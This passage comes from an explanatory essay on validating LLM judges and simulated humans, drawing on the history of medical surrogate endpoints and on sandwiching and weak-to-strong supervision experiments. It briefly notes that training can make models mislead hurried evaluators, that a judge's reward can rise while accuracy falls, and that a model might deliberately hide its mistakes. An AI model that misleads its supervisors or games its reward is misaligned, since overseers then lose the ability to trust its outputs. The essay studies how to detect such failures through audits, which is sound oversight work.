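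*SoundnessBench* (2026) also shows how much results depend on the prompt. With one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5% of the unsound ones. A developer who tested it only on sound proposals would have seen no errors. With a more critical prompt, it caught 56% of the unsound proposals but rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

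The *TASTE* labels are a proxy too, since nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If a future model disagrees with the researchers, it may have worse judgment or it may have noticed something they missed, and the benchmark could not be used to tell which. On most of the original pairs, the researchers also had no stable shared view for a simulated researcher to reproduce, so a model that scored 77% on the 92 selected pairs would still be unproven on the rest.

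### Tasks beyond human ability

For some tasks, even experts will have no reliable answer. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to follow. If people can't tell whether that code is safe, an accurate simulation of them can't either. If a simulation could judge the code better than people, developers would need a reason to trust it other than its agreement with people's past verdicts.

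Researchers study this situation by creating a smaller version of it, in which someone knows the answer but the supervisor doesn't. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed one such design in 2021, later called sandwiching. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Non-experts supervise the model on a task they could not do well alone, using the method under test, such as a debate or an AI assistant.
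2. Experts, who took no part in the supervision, judge the results.
3. The researchers compare the non-experts' verdicts with the experts', and with what the non-experts and the model achieve separately.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. They did substantially better than the chatbot or people alone. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to hurried evaluators, had a similar structure. Together, they show that sandwiching can detect both a method that helps supervisors and a model that misleads them.

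Weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of Anthropic's study, replaces the non-experts with a weak model. The weak model labels examples, the researchers train a stronger model on those labels, and they measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives its teacher's mistakes. A common measure, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, is

share of the gap recovered = (result − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

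Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and a strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. This method is cheaper than sandwiching, but it adds another proxy by using the weak model in place of a human supervisor. The weak model's mistakes may not resemble those of a person supervising a more capable model, and the strong model may be more or less likely to copy them than to copy a person's.

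Both designs need someone who knows the right answer, so they can't include the cases that matter most, where nobody does. Sandwiching also depends on the quality of its experts. It works well for exam questions with agreed answers, but the experts in *TASTE* would have been a poor standard for judging research proposals before they talked to one another. Experts also can't catch errors that no person would notice, so a method could pass every sandwiching experiment and still fail on a future model that makes such errors or deliberately hides its mistakes.

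This is the extrapolator's circle again. Researchers can't know that supervising today's models is a good guide to supervising far more capable ones without knowing how the more capable ones behave. Steel's answer helps a little. If a method relies on the supervisor checking one short step of an argument at a time, researchers can ask whether people will still be able to check such steps when the whole argument is too hard for them to follow. They don't need to ask this about a mathematical proof that a computer program can verify. But the steps in a plan to change a country's tax system may depend on judgments that nobody can check.

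Researchers can also widen the gap between supervisor and model in stages and see whether the method keeps working. If it helps less as the gap widens, they have good reason not to rely on it beyond the range they tested. If it helps just as much, it has passed a harder test, but still only on questions whose answers the experts knew.

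## A validation regime that would catch a failing proxy

Some future systems may do work that no expert can check, but most known proxy failures involved questions that people could have answered. A trial that counted deaths revealed the harm from the arrhythmia drugs, and anyone who read a few of the chatbot's answers could have seen that it ignored its users. The difficulty is making sure that someone checks in time, and medicine has tried several ways of doing this since the 1990s, with mixed results.

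### Rules for animal research

In 2009, the STAIR group revised its 1999 criteria for stroke drugs. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Interleukin-1 Receptor Antagonist* lists 13 updated requirements. A drug should work in at least two laboratories and two species, in both sexes, and in animals with other illnesses. It should also work when given an hour or more after the artery is blocked, and the benefit should last at least four weeks.

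So far the criteria have not led to a successful drug. Tauskela and Blondeau (2025), in *How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?*, count more than 100 clinical trials of drugs to protect the brain during or soon after a stroke, all of which failed. These failures may be only weak evidence about the criteria, because few drugs met them. The drugs that companies tested in patients had also done no better in animals than the drugs they didn't test in patients.

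Researchers disagree about whether NXY-059, the best-known failure, met the criteria. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that it met all of them, while *The case for neuregulin-1 as a clinical treatment for stroke*, which promotes a different treatment, reports that it did not. If experts can't agree on such a well-studied drug, the criteria are too vague to work as a test.

The ARRIVE guidelines, first published in 2010, list what a paper on animal research should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* tested whether a journal could improve reporting by asking for a completed checklist. In 2015, researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to this request or to the usual procedure. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Compliance rose for only one part of the checklist, the details of how the animals were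 kept, from 52.1% to 74.1%.

Stricter enforcement may work better. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites evidence that ten *Nature* journals improved reporting by making a checklist compulsory. But it also found that some authors' checklists did not match their papers. And a complete report only lets readers judge how well researchers ran an experiment, which doesn't help if the animal is a poor model.

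*A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 studies that each ran the same experiment in several laboratories with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The multi-laboratory studies took more precautions against bias, and their effects were on average 0.72 standard deviations smaller.

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, used simulations based on 440 animal studies to compare single-laboratory and multi-laboratory designs. A single laboratory uses similar animals in similar conditions, so its result may hold only there. Adding more animals narrows the confidence interval around that local result, which makes the interval more likely to miss the true effect. Using two to four laboratories raised the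 share of intervals containing the true effect by up to 42 percentage points, without more animals. A developer who uses one LLM judge with one prompt has a similar problem. Using several models and prompts would give a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the models share.

*Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually strict experiment, the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network. Six laboratories tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents. A separate centre assigned the treatments at random and sent the drugs out in identical vials. The people who scored behaviour on video did not know which treatment each animal had received.

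The team had set rules in advance for dropping treatments. The first stage used young, healthy mice and eliminated nothing. The next two added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure, and eliminated five of the six treatments, leaving only uric acid. An earlier trial in patients had found no overall benefit from uric acid, according to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, although it seemed to help 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically. Researchers plan a new trial in such patients. The network has shown that strict testing removes weak candidates, but it is still unknown whether uric acid works in people.

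### Ciani's three levels of evidence

Reforms of surrogate endpoints have dealt more directly with whether the proxy predicts the target. Oriana Ciani and colleagues proposed a framework that is now common among the agencies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for. It has three levels, which Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, number from the weakest to the strongest:

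| Level | Evidence in medicine | Equivalent for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A biological reason to expect the surrogate to predict the outcome | A reason to expect the model to judge as people do, such as its training on human writing |
| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes | The judge agrees with people about individual answers |
| 1 | In randomised trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome | Changes that raise the judge's score more also help people more |

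Before CAST, suppression of extra heartbeats had evidence at levels 3 and 2 but not at level 1. Most LLM judges are in the same position today.

Level 1 evidence also has to come from similar treatments for the same disease. Taylor and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which predicts deaths well for statins but seems less reliable for fibrates, another type of drug that changes blood fats.

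The rate at which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood is a surrogate that has passed validation. Trials use it because chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to destroy the kidneys. Across 66 trials, a treatment's effect on that rate over three years predicted its effect on serious kidney outcomes with an R² of 0.97. When a treatment did not change the rate, the predicted effect on those outcomes was close to zero. The surrogate may have predicted so well partly because it overlapped with the outcomes, which usually included a severe loss of filtering as well as dialysis and transplants. Developers would create a similar overlap if they tested one LLM judge against another instead of against people.

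People may not follow a validation framework even when one exists. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, 2025) examined cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England and Wales. Across 18 appraisals, the companies' submissions relied on 37 surrogates. The companies supported 11 with evidence from randomised trials, seven with observational evidence, 12 with clinical opinion, and seven with no evidence. NICE recommended 17 of the 18 drugs, two of them through a special fund. Weak validation evidently did not stop many drugs, though NICE may have had other good reasons to recommend them.

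The pass mark also varies. Germany's assessment agency treats an R² of 0.72 as a high association between effects. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) uses 0.85 and reports that about 23% of cancer surrogates reach it. If a company could choose the pass mark after seeing its results, it could make more surrogates pass.

### Conditional approval

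The FDA also qualifies biomarkers for a stated context of use. Any company can then rely on the biomarker for that purpose without making the case again. In 2023, European regulators similarly accepted the rate at which kidneys lose filtering capacity as a validated surrogate for the progression of kidney disease. Qualifying a biomarker this way spreads the cost of validation across many companies and makes unsupported uses easier to notice.

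Accelerated approval covers surrogates that are not yet trusted in this way. A company may sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Gonzalez and colleagues note that some of these later trials did not find longer survival or contradicted the earlier promising results. The FDA can then withdraw its approval. In 2011 it did so for bevacizumab in breast cancer, a use it had approved more than three years earlier because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials had found a smaller delay and no gain in survival. The rule worked, but many women had taken the drug before the FDA withdrew approval.

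*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) modifies nine items in a standard checklist for trial plans, to improve trials before they start. Its most useful advice is to record the target outcome as well as the surrogate, even in a trial too small to show conclusively how the treatment affects that outcome. Such data can reveal unexpected harm, and researchers can combine them across trials to obtain level 1 evidence. But the checklist does not require anyone to change a trial's design, and it does not cover validation methods. The experience with ARRIVE suggests that a voluntary checklist will have a limited effect.

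### Replacing one proxy with another

Some researchers would rather replace animal experiments than improve them. Sueur proposes moving gradually between 2026 and 2040 to human cells, miniature lab-grown tissues, chips that imitate organs, and computer models. US law already permits this, because the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 removed the requirement to test drugs on animals.

Testing on human cells avoids some differences between species. Human liver cells, for example, have a transporter, absent in mice, that carries fialuridine into mitochondria. But a cluster of liver cells is still a proxy for a patient. Sueur accepts that chips imitating tumours do not yet reproduce a real tumour's mixture of cells well, and that diseases affecting several organs are hard to model outside a body.

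Sueur also argues that the best of these methods are now more relevant to humans than the animals they would replace. That is mainly a claim about construct validity. To show that the methods predict better, researchers would need to test them on drugs whose results in patients are already known, including drugs that failed. A company that replaces human raters with a language model needs the same kind of comparison, because well-known faults in the old proxy are a good reason to look for another but don't show that the new one is better.

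### Eight steps for simulated humans

A developer could combine the useful parts of these reforms into the following procedure. Each step would have exposed a failure that people discovered too late or could easily have missed.

1. *State the context of use.* Developers write down which model will judge, with which prompt, what it will judge, for which users, and which decision depends on the result. They also state whether the target is what people would say or what is correct. Bernard Lown wanted to suppress arrhythmias only in severe cases, and a written context of use would have shown that the later, wider prescribing needed evidence of its own.

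2. *Fix the test in advance.* This covers the sample, the measure, the pass mark and the kinds of change to which the result will apply. It would have prevented the dispute over whether to count the awkward ENGAGE group in the amyloid analysis. In a simulation from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a judge predicts the effects of one kind of change well (R² = 0.72) and of another hardly at all (0.02). A company that pools the two and accepts a 5% rate of harmful adoptions gets 10.6% among changes of the second kind. Developers should also check how they chose the past changes in their records. If they ran trials only on changes that the judge already liked, the usual correction for noise can make a moderately good judge look perfect.

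3. *Include changes known to do nothing and changes known to harm.* Cui and colleagues found that simulated participants showed significant effects in most of the experiments where people had shown none. A developer who tests only real improvements would never see this. Harmful changes matter as well. An animal model of stroke that still shows a benefit from tirilazad, which left patients worse off, should count as having failed. Developers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can make a chatbot's answers worse on purpose without hurting anyone.

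4. *Measure intervention-level validity on unseen changes.* This would have revealed the weakness of complete tumour response in breast cancer, which predicted which patients would do well but not which treatments would help. The changes must be new to the judge, in case it has memorised the results. There must also be plenty of them. With 100 past changes, the adoption rule in Schultzberg's simulation exceeded its permitted error rate in 20% of cases, and with 400 it did so in 6%.

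5. *Report results by group.* The simulated customers that fitted speakers of African American English badly looked much better on average. Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 human labels, so ten groups may need nearly 4,000.

6. *Test again after optimisation.* People compare answers from several stages of training, and experts with plenty of time check a smaller sample. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, this would have shown accuracy falling while the judge's reward rose. The experts are necessary because training can also produce answers that mislead ordinary raters.

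7. *Repeat the test when either model changes.* Replacing one version of Claude with another as the customer moved an agent's measured success rate by nine points. A new chatbot can invalidate the test too, even if the judge stays the same.

8. *Set a withdrawal rule.* Developers decide in advance what result will end the judge's use, who will make that decision, and what will replace the judge. After CAST, sales of a similar drug rose. Nobody had agreed beforehand what a bad result would mean for the rest of the class.

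The person who applies the withdrawal rule should not be the one whose product it would delay. In the stroke network, the centre that analysed the results ran none of the animal experiments.

### How a proxy in use hides its errors

A judge that passes every test can still fail later, and relying on its scores may keep its users from seeing the failure. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the company runs A/B tests only when the judge's score is inconclusive, so it no longer learns how customers respond to the changes with the largest gains or losses in score. If large gains in score stop helping customers, the remaining A/B tests may not show it.

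Schultzberg proves that such data are consistent with any failure rate among the adopted changes, from 0% to 100%. More data of the same kind would not help. The company has to randomly select some of the changes it would have adopted based on the judge's verdict and test them on customers. If it tested only the changes on which the judge had low confidence, it would miss those the judge got wrong with high confidence.

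In a simulation, the company considers 150 changes in each round and aims for at most 10% of those it adopts to be harmful. From the seventh round, changes that greatly improve the judge's score no longer help customers as much, as might happen if engineers had learned to tailor changes to the judge. The company still adopts about 19 changes a round, but 31% of them are now harmful.

Watching the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs and gave a false alarm before the problem began in 4.7%. When the company audited 40% of the changes it would have adopted, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. The average number of harmful adoptions after the problem began fell from 59 to 23.

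The number of audits matters most, and a 40% audit rate produced few of them because the company adopted few changes. Suppose a model approves an agent's actions and 10% of its decisions are wrong. The chance that n random audits find no error is 0.9ⁿ. For n = 29 this is 4.7%, so 29 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If people check 5% of decisions, the model will make about 580 decisions before they have done 29 audits, and about 58 of those will be wrong.

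| Share of decisions that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Decisions made by then, at a 5% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

At the rate in the last row, if each wrong approval deleted one company's records, about 60 companies might lose theirs before an auditor was likely to find a case. To catch such rare errors, developers can plant dangerous actions and check whether the model blocks them.

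One error is also too few to estimate the error rate precisely, since one in 29 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. A single error should therefore lead to more audits before anyone withdraws the model, unless it is serious enough to justify stopping at once.

### AI preference labels for a chatbot

Suppose a company wants an LLM judge to supply a million preference labels for training a chatbot. The company limits the context of use to everyday requests in English from adults and excludes medical and legal advice. For questions of fact, the target is the answer careful raters would prefer after checking the claims. For tone, it is the answer users prefer. The company fixes its tests and pass marks before it collects any results.

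To test the judge on changes that don't affect people's preferences, the company might turn paragraphs into lists or have the judge's own model paraphrase the answers. It would first confirm that people are evenly split between the original and altered versions. An unbiased judge should then choose the altered version in about 47% to 53% of 1,000 pairs. If the judge chooses the paraphrases more often than that, it is probably biased towards its own style. Comparing two sets of answers from the same chatbot would be a poor test, because even a biased judge would choose each set about half the time.

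The company deliberately makes some answers worse by inserting false dates, padding them with repetition, or stating existing mistakes more confidently. The judge should reject these versions at least as often as careful raters do.

Intervention-level validity is harder to measure because it depends on the chatbot that results from training on the labels. For each of several training methods, the company can train one small chatbot on AI labels and another on human labels, then have people compare the results. It can't afford hundreds of these experiments, so the evidence will be limited, and the company should rely more on checks during and after the main training run.

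During training, people label a random 1% of the comparisons without seeing the judge's choice. A single disagreement doesn't prove the judge wrong, because two people often disagree too, so the company tracks the rate of agreement. If the judge agreed with people on 80% of comparisons during validation, about 500 random labels give a good chance of detecting a fall to 75%. Labelling 1% of a million comparisons produces 10,000 labels, enough for 500 in each of 20 groups of users or types of request. The company can also use these labels to correct estimates based on the judge's scores, using prediction-powered inference.

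The withdrawal rule might be to stop training if agreement falls below 75% overall or in any group, or if people prefer the chatbot from an earlier stage. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%, so the company should collect new labels for any group below 75% before deciding whether to stop. It could use human labels for that group's requests in the meantime. The company repeats the tests when it replaces the judge or starts on the next chatbot.

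Because people and the judge may make some of the same errors, a smaller sample should go to experts, who can spend an hour on an answer if necessary.

### Evidence for other jobs

The evidence a simulated human needs depends on what happens if it is wrong.

| Job | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which studies to run with people | Past simulations picked better ideas than chance | The studies themselves |
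| Supplying preference labels | People judge chatbots trained on AI labels to be as good, in every group that matters | Random human labels, and expert review after training |
| Playing customers | Changes that help with simulated customers also help with real ones | Trials of each new agent with real customers |
| Rating an agent after a conversation | The ratings match those of people who used the agent | Ratings from a random share of users |
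| Forecasting a survey | Accurate forecasts for new questions, including for small groups | Real surveys on a random share of questions |
| Judging in oversight experiments | Methods that help model judges also help people | The main comparisons repeated with people |
| Approving an agent's actions | Blocks planted dangerous actions of each kind | Random audits, and the user's own permission for major actions |

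Choosing studies needs the least evidence because a mistake wastes only a study. Approving actions needs the most, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

Playing a customer and rating the agent are separate tasks, even when one model does both. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were too high, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. τ-bench's automatic database check could not replace these ratings, because its results were only weakly related to people's opinions of the service. A company could therefore have good evidence for using simulated conversations but none for using the ratings the model gives afterward.

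### What it costs, and what human reviewers miss

At the prices in AlpacaFarm, a million AI labels would cost about $6,000 and a million human labels about $300,000. Auditing the AI labels with 10,000 human labels would add about $3,000, bringing the total to 3% of the cost of using people throughout. If expert labels cost $20 each, 10,000 would cost $200,000, so the company might buy only 500, for $10,000, and use them where ordinary raters are least reliable. The validation tests before training would add to these costs, and for a small job they could cost more than asking people.

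Rigorous testing is expensive in medicine too. Tauskela and Blondeau cite an estimate that a single study of old rodents of both sexes could cost $100,000. They also suggest that better methods have not brought drug companies back to the field. AI developers could share costs, as drug companies do when the FDA qualifies a biomarker. But a shared test would soon lose its value if its questions and answers entered the training data of later judges. Each new judge would also still need testing.

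The regime can also delay improvements, so if it holds back a better chatbot for three months, users go without the benefit. Schultzberg's audits reduce this problem because the company releases the change to most customers while testing it on a small share. Releasing a change before testing is finished is reasonable when it only affects wording, but not when it lets the chatbot delete files.

The most serious objection is that human reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose auditors notice only 70% of wrong decisions. When 10% of decisions are wrong, they find an error in 7% of audits, so they need 42 audits instead of 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. False alarms are a bigger problem. If auditors wrongly object to 5% of good decisions, there is a 77% chance that they will object at least once in 29 audits of a perfect model. A second reviewer should therefore examine each objection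 before it counts against the model.

Extra audits do not help if every auditor misses the same kind of error. Developers can check for this by putting human raters through the third step of the regime as well. If raters accept most of the answers with planted mistakes, they need more time, better tools or more expertise before anyone uses them as the standard. If the judge catches many more planted mistakes than the raters do, developers have good reason to prefer it for finding mistakes of that kind. They still need people to check a random sample of the answers for mistakes that nobody thought to plant.
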